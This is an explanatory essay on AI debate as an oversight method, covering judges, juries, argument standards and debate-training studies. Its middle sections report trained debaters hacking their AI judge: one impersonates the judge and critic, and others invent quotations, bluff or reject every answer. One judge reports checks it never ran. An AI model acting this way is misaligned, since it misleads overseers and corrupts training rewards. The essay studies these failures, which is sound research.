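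Results for AI judges are mixed. AI judges that Rahman and colleagues gave human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit from debate when the judge was a weaker model. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (which may be chance), and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much stronger judges are now available. But the two larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so the debate could add little and gave the wrong side a chance to talk them out of the right answer.

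### Would a jury do better?

One possible remedy for individual judges' mistakes is to use several judges. Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges into small panels and calculated how each panel would have voted. The share of panels with the right answer rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the judge's stated confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study.

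Most of that gain came from the debate, not the voting. Individually, the same people were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so simple voting added about one percentage point and weighting votes by confidence added about four. The percentages fit 72 panels, so the difference between the two voting rules is two panels.

Weighting judges' votes by their confidence helps only if confident judges are more often right. In Carro and colleagues' debates they were, and judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side. Weighting would give extra votes to a debater who can make judges feel sure.

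Discussion did not improve human judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before panels discussed the debate and 62.2% afterwards. Among AI judges, discussion mostly produced conformity. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge who was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven AI judges with different personas, drawn at random from five models. These results favour using mixed panels, or voting before discussion if the panel is not mixed.

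Voudouris (2026) explains in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards whatever the judge systematically gets wrong. A jury helps if its members make different mistakes, but if they share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it. If seven jurors vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time. But if the debaters find a question on which each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time, which is worse than asking one juror.

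Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop this argument in a longer paper, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), and call for research on jury design. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper holds that juries should be tested on the worst claims debaters could steer them to, whereas Carro and colleagues assigned the statements their own debaters argued for. In a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving draws a related distinction between the questions people normally face and those that reach them once debaters have learned to play well, which could be very strange. Someone who is rarely wrong about ordinary software may still be an unreliable judge of the one point a trained debater chooses to raise.

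### Counting reasons instead of weighing them

The verbosity condition is the hardest of the four to call a trick. The manipulated side added a relevant reason with supporting facts, not empty words, and the other side did not answer it. An extra reason can make an argument more cogent, so a judge who moved a little towards that side was not necessarily being foolish.

Human judges can side with a poorly supported argument because reasons for it are easy to find. Liu and colleagues had a language model produce two incriminating and two exculpatory reasons for each suspect, guilty or innocent, and it did so every time. In the necklace story, the innocent suspect was a colonel who had been near the bedroom and whose baggy suit had large pockets. One judge found the side accusing the colonel "more persuasive" because the pockets offered a better opportunity than marks in a carpet. That side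 had been given an extra reason. But the colonel had handed over his coat on arrival, which weakened the argument about his pockets.

If a debater can find two reasons for either conclusion, the fact that it has found two is no evidence for its conclusion. What matters is how much more likely each reason would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false. Suppose the judge starts with even odds on whether the patch is correct. Debater A gives four reasons: the tests pass, the change is short, its author is experienced, and a colleague liked it. Say that each is 1.2 times as likely for a correct patch as for a faulty one, and that they are independent. B offers one screenshot of a crash on an empty list, which the judge considers 20 times as likely if the patch is faulty. The odds that the patch is correct are then

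1.2⁴ / 20 ≈ 0.10

or a probability of about 9%. A judge who counts reasons would side with A by four to one. And if A's four reasons all reflect the same opinion of the author, they are worth less than 1.2⁴.

AI systems are well placed to exploit judges who count arguments instead of weighing them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. They link this advantage to the amount of information AI supplies. Although a large amount of information is useful to a judge who can check it, one who can't is left with an impression of how much there was, and both debaters can produce as much as the format allows. A length limit stops one side from outwriting the other, but a debater can still fill the space with four weak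 points instead of one strong one.

The opponent can point out that most of A's reasons are irrelevant to empty lists, as long as the judge does not penalise dropped arguments.

### Is it enough that a premise sounds plausible?

Some marking schemes leave acceptability to the judge's common sense. Judges do have some sense of what is plausible, and it responds to reasons. Carro and colleagues' judges had no instruction in logic, yet they changed from a wrong belief to a right one more often than the reverse. The debaters were equally eloquent copies of the same model, so style alone should not have moved the judges towards the truth.

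But people evidently cannot tell which part of their impression comes from the evidence. Most people who saw a manipulated debate could not identify the manipulated side, and familiarity with the technique made no difference. Telling judges to accept only what they find reasonable will therefore not help much, because the judges in these studies presumably thought they were already doing that. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists, which some courts have tried, but have not tested them on debates.

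A judge's sense of plausibility is more useful for choosing what to question than for deciding what to accept. If Debater A's claim that the program rejects empty lists sounds odd, the judge should ask about it. If it sounds right, the judge's only reasons to believe it are still A's word and the judge's own expectations, which A may have chosen the claim to suit. When the verdict depends on such a claim, the judge should ask for evidence to inspect. If neither side can provide any, the judge should report a probability near the initial one, however convincing the speeches were.

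## What do AI debaters learn when an AI judge's verdict is their reward?

Training a language model takes more verdicts than people can supply, so developers often use another model as the judge. The debater then argues before the same judge repeatedly, and it may learn to solve problems better or learn what that judge gets wrong.

The first good evidence that persuasive debaters help judges came from models that nobody had trained to debate. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and letting another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. The debates were about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read:

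| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% right | 54% right | 76% right |
| People | 60% right | 78% right | 88% right |

The AI judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, but less often when a consultant arguing alone was more persuasive. In a debate, persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the other side, presumably because the story contained better quotations for the right answer.

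These judges also had some protection. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story word for word, and judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations. Each debater could use at most 150 words per round, partly because AI judges tended to favour longer arguments.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison between debate and consultancy to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and found a smaller advantage for debate. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters finding the relevant passage for the judge rather than from the judge checking answers better.

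Picking the best of 16 attempts also applies mild pressure, because it can only select from things the debater was already fairly likely to write. Reinforcement learning can gradually teach the debater to write things it would almost never have written before training.

### Training against a judge that never changes

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model under that stronger pressure. They used competition mathematics problems and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge, which stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The larger model started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

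They compared three kinds of training. In the first, a generator wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. The second added a critic, played by the same model, whose reward rose as the generator's fell. In the third, a program compared each answer with an answer key. This gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
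|---|---|---|
| Generator alone, AI judge | 3 | 72.6% |
| Generator and critic, AI judge | 4 | 74.7% |
| Generator alone, answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The researchers used the answer key to measure how well the judge was doing, but not to train the first two groups. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance:

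MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of right answers that the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number of right answers that it rejects. *FP* and *TN* are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. In the earlier example, the system is right half the time and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.70. If the system learns to get 60% of its wrong answers accepted, its reward rises but the coefficient falls to 0.35.

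Something like this happened to the lone generator. Its reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak after about 40% of training.

Debate raises peak accuracy by only two percentage points, but that is 45% of the gap between the lone generator and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this estimate is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

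The lack of a later decline in accuracy matters more in practice, because debate is meant for tasks without an answer key, where nobody can see accuracy peak and stop training in time. But the debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. A generator that learns more slowly may also take longer to learn to fool the judge. Training a lone generator at the same slow pace would show how much of the benefit came from the critic.

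### Writing the judge's lines

The lone generator impersonated the other participants by adding comments to its solutions as though the judge, or a critic who wasn't there, had already checked and approved them. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The generator also used authoritative language, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

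Kenton and colleagues print one of these solutions, which answers the following problem. During the day, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order to the top of a pile, and a secretary always types the top letter. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

The generator reasoned that any of the first seven letters might still be in the pile, and that letter 9 would then arrive and be typed first. Each of the seven letters is either there or not, so it answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or it might arrive after some of the others have gone. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 1 places where letter 9 could come in the order, plus the possibility that it is already done. The right answer is therefore

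∑ C(7, *k*)(*k* + 2) = 704, for *k* from 0 to 7

After its answer, the generator wrote several paragraphs of imaginary reactions, including "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in this study) and "Easy win". The judge called the reasoning sound. But in its summary, the judge wrote that the secretary typed letter 9 last, when the generator had said letter 9 was typed first, so the judge hadn't followed the argument it was approving.

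The generator never gave a reason for the decisive premise, which was about when letter 9 arrives. A critic would only have had to ask, "What if letter 9 comes later?"

### What the critic learned

With a critic, the generator did not develop this habit of impersonation, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to nitpick, for example by complaining that a problem did not say whether its numbers had to be real. Such complaints sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

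Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and said that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. Another told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way. They often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding earned no reward.

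Rewards overrode dishonest instructions too. In another experiment, the researchers told the generator to give a convincing wrong answer. At first it obeyed, though it sometimes mentioned the instruction in its solution. Training then taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt is a mild test, since a model made dishonest by training might be much harder to change. Still, both results suggest that debaters respond more to what the judge accepts than to their instructions.

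The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The judge was now easily swayed, and the critic relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were nearly all about copying mistakes.

This weak judge's performance held up better when the debate had a third turn, in which the generator replied to the critic. The generator's accuracy also nearly matched that of a two-turn debate before the stronger judge. In one case the critic vaguely urged the judge to examine a derivative, the generator replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge rightly accepted the solution. But the generator also learned to answer the critic's capitals and accusations with its own. Preliminary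 tests found no benefit from the extra turn for the stronger judge.

In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the critic lies as long as the generator's first answers get better, because those are all that people see when they use the trained model.

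That seems too relaxed, because the same model plays both parts. The post warns that a coding agent rewarded for altering its tests could learn the general lesson that the end justifies the means. Similarly, a model rewarded for inventing quotations as a critic might become more willing to invent things elsewhere. The researchers leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

### Why critics needed a word limit

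The critic achieved this only under strict limits. In preliminary runs without them, its criticisms grew much longer, it won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The judge favoured length, as Khan and colleagues' AI judges had. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

They therefore limited each criticism or reply to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a player went over the limit. The generator's solution and both players' private reasoning had no word limit. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

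A word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. "This step assumes what it is meant to prove" takes nine words, but showing a weak judge where the assumption enters may take 300. The limit is therefore likely to hurt the best criticisms as well as the worst. It also doesn't make the judge any better at telling length from substance. A better rule might restrict how many accusations a critic can make and give it more room to support each one, though the critic could pad that support too.

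Critics may also have struggled to convince the judge when they were right. In a further experiment, the researchers trained only the critic and based its rewards on the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when rewarded for classifying them itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to sway.

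Two other attempts to help the judge did worse than the generator alone. One had the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one, which led to faster hacking. The other required solutions in short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. Accuracy then peaked lower and fell faster, perhaps because the format got in the way of the mathematics. Splitting an argument into small steps evidently doesn't help much if the judge will accept bad steps.

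### When a flaw does not settle the answer

The judge's prompt, which Kenton and colleagues print in an appendix, already included warnings about some of these tactics. It had instructions to ignore persuasive language, and to examine criticisms carefully because the critic looks for flaws even in correct solutions. The version used with the lone generator also included the first warning, but the judge still fell for the impersonations.

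The prompt also has a rule about premises. A solution may use facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proof, but the judge should call it incorrect if it relies on a more advanced result without proving it. The judge decides which results count as advanced, and the prompt includes a warning that the generator may cite results that do not exist.

This is a sensible rule for accepting premises, since it allows common knowledge and requires support for anything else. But it conflicts with the main instruction that the generator wins if its final answer is correct. A generator that reaches the right answer by using a real theorem without proving it wins under the main instruction but loses under the rule for premises.

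Ruling on the final answer is difficult for another reason: a flaw in the generator's reasoning doesn't show that the answer is wrong. A judge that finds one can no longer rely on the solution and may have to solve the problem alone. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is much harder than spotting one bad step, and that it removes part of the advantage theorists expected from debate.

In some cases the flaw is enough. One problem involved three positive numbers whose product is 1, and whose sum plus the sum of their reciprocals is 8. It asked for the smallest possible product of those two sums. The generator worked out that the sum of the numbers must be at least about 3.62 and calculated the product there as about 15.86. The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that no three numbers that meet these conditions have that sum.

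The judge checked this claim. At the supposed minimum, the three numbers would have to be equal. Since their product is 1, each would be 1, and their sum would be 3 instead of 3.62. So the critic was right that the supposed minimum can't occur, and it therefore isn't the minimum. The judge still spent much of its verdict trying and failing to find the true minimum, which is about 15.97.

An answer can also be easier to test than to find. Another problem asked for the smallest whole number that, when its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are rounded down, differs from all of them and leaves them all different. The generator answered 1024. While checking this, the judge miscalculated the eighth root and then wrote that 1024 was the known answer to this competition problem. Relying on that recollection would have led to the wrong verdict, but the judge eventually recalculated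 and found that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. It could therefore reject 1024 without finding the right answer, 4096.

Neither shortcut is available when a solution's only flaw is an unproved step. Elasky and colleagues describe a trial debate in which the proposer reached the right number by assuming, without proof, that a particular sequence was best. The critic accepted the assumption, and the answer counted as correct because it matched the answer key. In another trial debate, the critic endorsed a wrong answer of 300 after checking mainly that the arithmetic led to it. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments for this reason, and suggest grading the reasoning with a rubric instead.

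### A critic that condemned everything

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment, in which accuracy rose but judge hacking got worse. That team also trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics with a weaker judge. As in the Google DeepMind study, training with debate led to better answers than training a lone proposer, but worse answers than training with an answer key. But when the critic had two turns, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers.

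The critic had learned to denounce every solution as incomplete and inadequate, using strong, emotive language. When it had two turns, it would first say that the solution looked correct, then declare it wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected so much of its good work, probably because this training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, nearly every attempt fails, but a right answer is still five times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. The proposer therefore learns to be right, though more slowly and with more noise. If the critic became equally good at defeating right and wrong answers, the verdicts would no longer favor right answers and the proposer could not learn from them.

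The two studies differed in several ways at once:

| | Google DeepMind study | Concurrent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough that the model solved just under two-thirds at the start | Easier, so the model could already solve most of them unless its output was kept short |
| Critic's length per turn | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Who spoke last | The critic, or the generator in the three-turn version | The critic |
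| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the model the debaters started from |
| Judge during training | Stayed accurate for much longer than with a lone generator | Rejected more and more right answers |

Kenton and colleagues emphasize that the studies used different problems. A model that can already solve and check nearly all of its problems has little to gain from better mathematics, so it can mainly improve by becoming more persuasive. The word limit may matter at least as much, since their own critic also came to dominate when its length was not limited. The concurrent study used only one random seed, and its team put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the lone proposer, so the comparison is only suggestive.

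The evidence also conflicts on whether critics need training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debates with a fixed critic did no better than a lone generator, and they concluded that the critic must learn alongside the generator. But in a small coding experiment that picked the best of up to 20 attempts, adding a critic helped, and selecting the most successful criticisms as well added little. If a fixed critic is good enough, developers could skip training the critic and so avoid teaching it to bluff.

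### Claims to verify and testimony to accept

Elasky and colleagues did no training, so we can see when ordinary criticism helps an AI judge. They compared debate with open consultancy, which has no critic, on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids. The judge could see the problem and the proposed answer.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. They also had another model, Claude Opus, read a sample of verdicts and note whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The last two columns of this table cover only the verdicts that were correct:

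| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (may be chance) | 82% | 31% |
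| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, mainly because their judges got better at recognising wrong answers. In these pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to verify. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this. The judge also checked less when there was a critic, and tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony.

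One of the programming problems gives an example of verification. The task was to build a tree of *n* points with a given total for the sizes of its branches. The proposed program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge approved the program after checking that it worked on the problem's examples. With a critic, the judge tried three points and a total of 3, saw that the program would build a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

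A case from the gpt-oss pair closely resembles the patch that crashes on an empty list. The program gave the wrong output when its input was 0. The critic pointed to that input but misreported what the program would print. The judge then made a table of test results, in which it claimed that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed the right number. The program had no such rule, but the judge dismissed the criticism with 0.99 confidence.

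This judge reported a check it had not done, which is worse than believing the wrong debater. Critics made similar mistakes. One insisted that a puzzle grid had a 7 where it had a 6, and repeated this after the proposer quoted the row. A verdict can therefore be unsupported even when it appears to rest on a check.

Telling judges to be sceptical does not reliably solve the problem. The original prompt for the first pair instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. In some debates where both sides rightly agreed that a program was correct, the judge invented a bug and overruled them. When Elasky and colleagues removed the sceptical instructions, the judge's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but barely changed in debate, so debate's gain over consultancy fell to 7.3 points. The shorter prompt lowered scores for the gpt-oss judge, partly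 because more of the judge's verdicts were unreadable.

A critic helps a stronger judge less. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the first pair's debates, the gain from the critic fell to 3.3 points, because this judge was already much better on its own. The models in both training studies are well behind today's best, so newer judges might resist some of the cruder tactics. But Kenton and colleagues expect strong enough training to find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent.

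### When should the judge accept a critic's premise?

Elasky and colleagues can't separate their two conditions because they have only five pairs, and both conditions held in three and failed in two. Their results also don't show that a judge does better by verifying the critic's claims than by trusting them. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own score, so a judge that copied the critic would have done about as well.

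Late in the Google DeepMind study, training had led the critic to concede rarely, although about three-quarters of the solutions were right. A judge who accepted every objection would have been wrong about three times in four. When a critic objects to nearly everything, the judge learns almost nothing from the fact that it objects, and only what it says about the particular solution can help.

A judge should therefore rely on a check that neither debater controls when deciding whether to accept a critic's premise. Some premises are easy to check. For example, Khan and colleagues' program for verifying quotations would have caught the quotations that Kenton and colleagues' critic invented. It would not catch a real quotation used misleadingly, but it would remove one kind of lie that earns reward.

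Running the program would have settled the dispute about the input of 0, corrected the critic's mistake about what the program prints, and prevented the judge from making up the result.

Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says, before using debate. During training, developers should repeat both tests on problems with known answers, because a critic that passes at the start may later learn to bluff, and the judge may check less as the arguments become more polished.

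These checks work much better for mathematics and code than for research plans or questions of taste, where Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to find persuasive but unsound arguments substantially harder to recognise. If a critic says that an experiment has a hidden flaw, for example, there may be no quotation to match and no code to run. The judge could still ask what result the flaw would produce and whether the data show it, but it would need to understand the experiment well enough to judge the reply.

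## Which standard stops which kind of bad argument?

Kenton and colleagues trained critics that learned to nitpick, bluff and invent quotations, and no single standard stops all three. A standard fails if it allows a bad argument or rules it out on grounds that the judge cannot check.

The table below separates these two problems. The answer before each slash shows whether the standard, applied perfectly, rules the argument out. The answer after the slash shows whether a weak judge, here one who cannot read the code, could work out that result. An argument passes "acceptance by the judge" if this judge believes its premises and accepts its reasoning. It passes "survival of attack" if the debate ends with no good objection unanswered.

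| Bad argument | Soundness | Cogency | Acceptance by the judge | Survival of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident false premise | Yes / only by checking the premise | Yes, if it rests on the debater's word / yes | Only if the judge doubts it / yes | If the opponent rebuts it / if the judge can check the rebuttal |
| Fabricated quotation | Yes / yes, given the source | Yes, until someone finds it in the source / yes | Only if the judge doubts it / yes | If the opponent challenges it / yes, given the source |
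| Invalid step | Yes / often | Only if the support is weak / sometimes | Only if the judge rejects the step / yes | If the opponent challenges it / often |
| Circular argument | Only if its conclusion is false / no | Yes / if the circle is short | Only if the judge sees the circle / yes | If the opponent points it out / usually |
| Irrelevant but moving point | Only if nothing else supports the conclusion / often | Yes / usually | No, if it moves the judge / yes | If the opponent points it out / usually |
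| Hasty generalisation | Yes / yes | Yes / if the judge learns what the sample left out | Only if the judge wants more cases / yes | If the opponent finds a counterexample / if the judge can check it |
| Shifting definition | Yes / if the judge notices the shift | Yes / if the judge notices the shift | Only if the judge notices the shift / yes | If the opponent asks for one definition / often |
| Padding and jargon | No, if it is all true / no | No, it only sets them aside / partly | No / yes | Only if they hide a flaw that the opponent finds / with difficulty |
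| Selective emphasis | Yes, if the conclusion is false / no | No, until someone supplies the missing fact / yes | No / yes | If the opponent supplies the missing fact / if the judge can check it |
| Obfuscated argument | Yes / no | Usually, because small doubts add up / roughly | No, if each step looks plausible / yes | No, because the opponent cannot find the flaw / yes |

A judge can always apply the acceptance standard by consulting only its own beliefs. But this standard rules out only what the judge already distrusts, so it gives no protection against a persuasive bad argument. Soundness rules out most of the bad arguments on the list, but in the worst cases the judge can't tell that the argument is unsound.

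### The less obvious cells

Requiring soundness does not rule out irrelevant points. Suppose Debater A has a sound proof that the patch works on every non-empty list, and truthfully adds that the team gave up their weekend to write it. The argument is still sound, because adding a true premise to a sound argument leaves it valid and all its premises true.

Cogency does not rule out every invalid step, and this gap in the table is a merit because an invalid argument can still be a good one. For example, "All 400 tests pass, so the patch probably works on lists like the ones in the tests" is invalid but may still be cogent, because its conclusion claims no more than the evidence supports.

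**Shifting definition.** Debater A says that a correct patch is one that passes its tests, that this patch passes its tests, and that nobody should refuse to install a correct patch. Each claim sounds reasonable, but "correct" means "passes its tests" in the first and "works properly" in the last. If it means the same thing throughout, either the first claim or the last is false. A judge who can't read code could spot the change in meaning, but only by comparing claims that may be several paragraphs apart.

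**Selective emphasis.** In the earlier example, A cited ten lines of code that reject empty lists but left out the setting that switches those lines off. A's conclusion that no empty list can reach the patch is false, so the argument is unsound, but the judge can't tell. The argument is cogent on the evidence the judge has seen, so the judge can catch the error only if the opponent mentions the setting.

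**Obfuscated argument.** A judge who applies the sufficiency standard can reject a long argument because its small doubts add up, even without finding the flaw, but would also reject an equally long honest argument. A judge who applies the survival-of-attack standard would accept the obfuscated argument, because Debater B has nothing specific to object to.

### Which flaws do judges miss?

In *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), Shen, Yuan and colleagues measured how well language models resist different fallacies. They asked factual questions, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. If a model answered correctly and did not accept a false claim made without argument, they gave it up to three rounds of argument for that claim, all using the same type of fallacy. The table shows how often each of two models had not switched to the wrong answer after three rounds.

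| Fallacy | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting definition | 29% | 87% |
| Straw man | 57% | 85% |
| Appeal to authority | 80% | 80% |
| Hasty generalisation | 85% | 94% |
| Irrelevant point | 89% | 95% |
| Circular argument | 93% | 93% |

Both models are well behind today's best, so their absolute results matter less than the differences between types of argument. Shifting definitions hurt the Llama model's performance far more than circular arguments did, although both are usually flaws under the standards of soundness and cogency. The arguments also contained invented facts, so a model that gave way may have believed a false premise rather than missed a fallacy.

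Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more resistant to most of the fallacies, typically by 7 to 13 percentage points. The exception was the appeal to authority, where its resistance fell by about two points from an already low 39%. More reasoning evidently doesn't help if the model starts by trusting an authority it should have questioned.

People find it harder to see flaws in an argument when the writing is emotional. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, had language models add emotional language to fallacious arguments while keeping the reasoning the same. One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them, and the emotional version added an invitation to imagine the joy of watching them play. People's accuracy at telling whether an argument was fallacious fell by 5.5%, and their score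 for naming the fallacy fell by 14.5%. Participants found the emotional versions only slightly more convincing, so the emotional language mainly affected whether they noticed the flaw.

Chen and colleagues don't treat emotion as a fallacy, because fear is reasonable when the house is on fire. A judge who marks down every emotional sentence would penalise some relevant points. If the faulty patch runs in a hospital, the danger to patients is a good reason to demand more evidence, though it doesn't make a crash more likely.

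### Why "look for fallacies" is a poor instruction

A climate argument that cites a climatologist has the same form as one that cites a talk-show host, so a judge can't tell the good argument from the bad one by checking their form against a list of fallacies.

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, tested whether detectors can tell such pairs apart. They had a model write valid arguments of the same type as known fallacies, with good answers to the relevant critical question. Three people checked a sample and confirmed 67 of 72 as valid. A small classifier trained to find fallacies wrongly flagged 17% of valid comments in an ordinary test set, but 59% of these lookalikes. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 24% of the ordinary valid comments and 38% of the lookalikes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 54% and 67%.

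The size of this gap depends on the model and the prompt. Qwen3.6-27B showed almost no gap. When the researchers asked only whether an argument was fallacious, and not which type of fallacy it was, both Claude models flagged the lookalikes less often than the ordinary comments. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. But even the lowest of these false-alarm rates would help a critic in a debate. If A cites a well-qualified engineer who tested the patch thoroughly, B could simply call this an appeal to authority, and the judge might wrongly agree.

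Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) describes a competition that deliberately included valid arguments resembling fallacies. In the results Touché (2026) published in July, the best system working from ordinary text missed 22% of the fallacies and flagged 17% of the valid arguments, with an F1 score of 0.81. Entrants could also use versions of the texts that the organisers had rewritten knowing the answers, and the best F1 score with those was 0.96.

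In the organisers' example, someone originally concludes from two bad cars that Honda is overrated, and in the rewritten version the same person declares that every Honda ever made is exactly the same. A simple program that looked only at which words occurred scored 0.88 on the rewritten texts, so much of the answer could be predicted from word choice alone. Debaters who want to win have an incentive to make a hasty generalisation sound cautious instead, so a judge facing them should expect to do worse than the 0.81.

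Critical questions are a better instruction for judges because they cover what separates the good argument from a bad one that resembles it, such as whether the engineer tried an empty list.

### Three marks, one verdict

A judge who marks acceptability, relevance and sufficiency separately still has to combine the marks into a verdict. Suppose the judge marks each from 1 to 3. Debater A argues that the patch is correct because all 400 tests pass. This evidence is certain and relevant but far from sufficient. Debater B argues that the patch probably crashes because a colleague recalls a similar crash last month. This evidence is middling on all three criteria.

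| | Acceptability | Relevance | Sufficiency | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debater A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 | 1 | 9 |
| Debater B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 8 |
| Debater B after an attack on sufficiency | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1 | 4 |

A ranks higher by the mean and B by the minimum. The minimum fits cogency better, because obvious truths can't make up for missing evidence when it is used.

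Multiplying the marks favours A by 9 to 8, but on a scale from 0 to 2 the same judgments would give A a product of 0 and B a product of 1. The winner depends on whether the scale starts at 0 or 1, which should not matter. The mean and the minimum each give the same ranking on both scales.

However, the minimum is easy to exploit. If A persuades the judge that one colleague's memory is hardly any evidence, B's sufficiency falls to 1 and the two sides tie, even though A has not improved its own case. If the judge then breaks the tie with the mean, A wins by 2.33 to 1.67. A critic who knows that the judge uses the minimum needs to lower only one mark, and can put all its effort into the vaguest one.

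The minimum also becomes harsher as the number of marks grows. With about 21 marks, as in Henselmans and colleagues' study, a judge that wrongly gives a 1 once in a hundred marks will fail about 19% of good defences, if its mistakes are independent.

A judge could protect the minimum by lowering a mark only when the critic names something the judge can check, such as an unanswered critical question or a kind of input that no test covers. The objection "That is hardly any evidence" would then not lower the mark by itself, but "the colleague was describing a different program" could.

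Developers who train models with several criteria face the same choice. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to reward a model for its answers to medical and scientific questions. One of their rules was a weighted average:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

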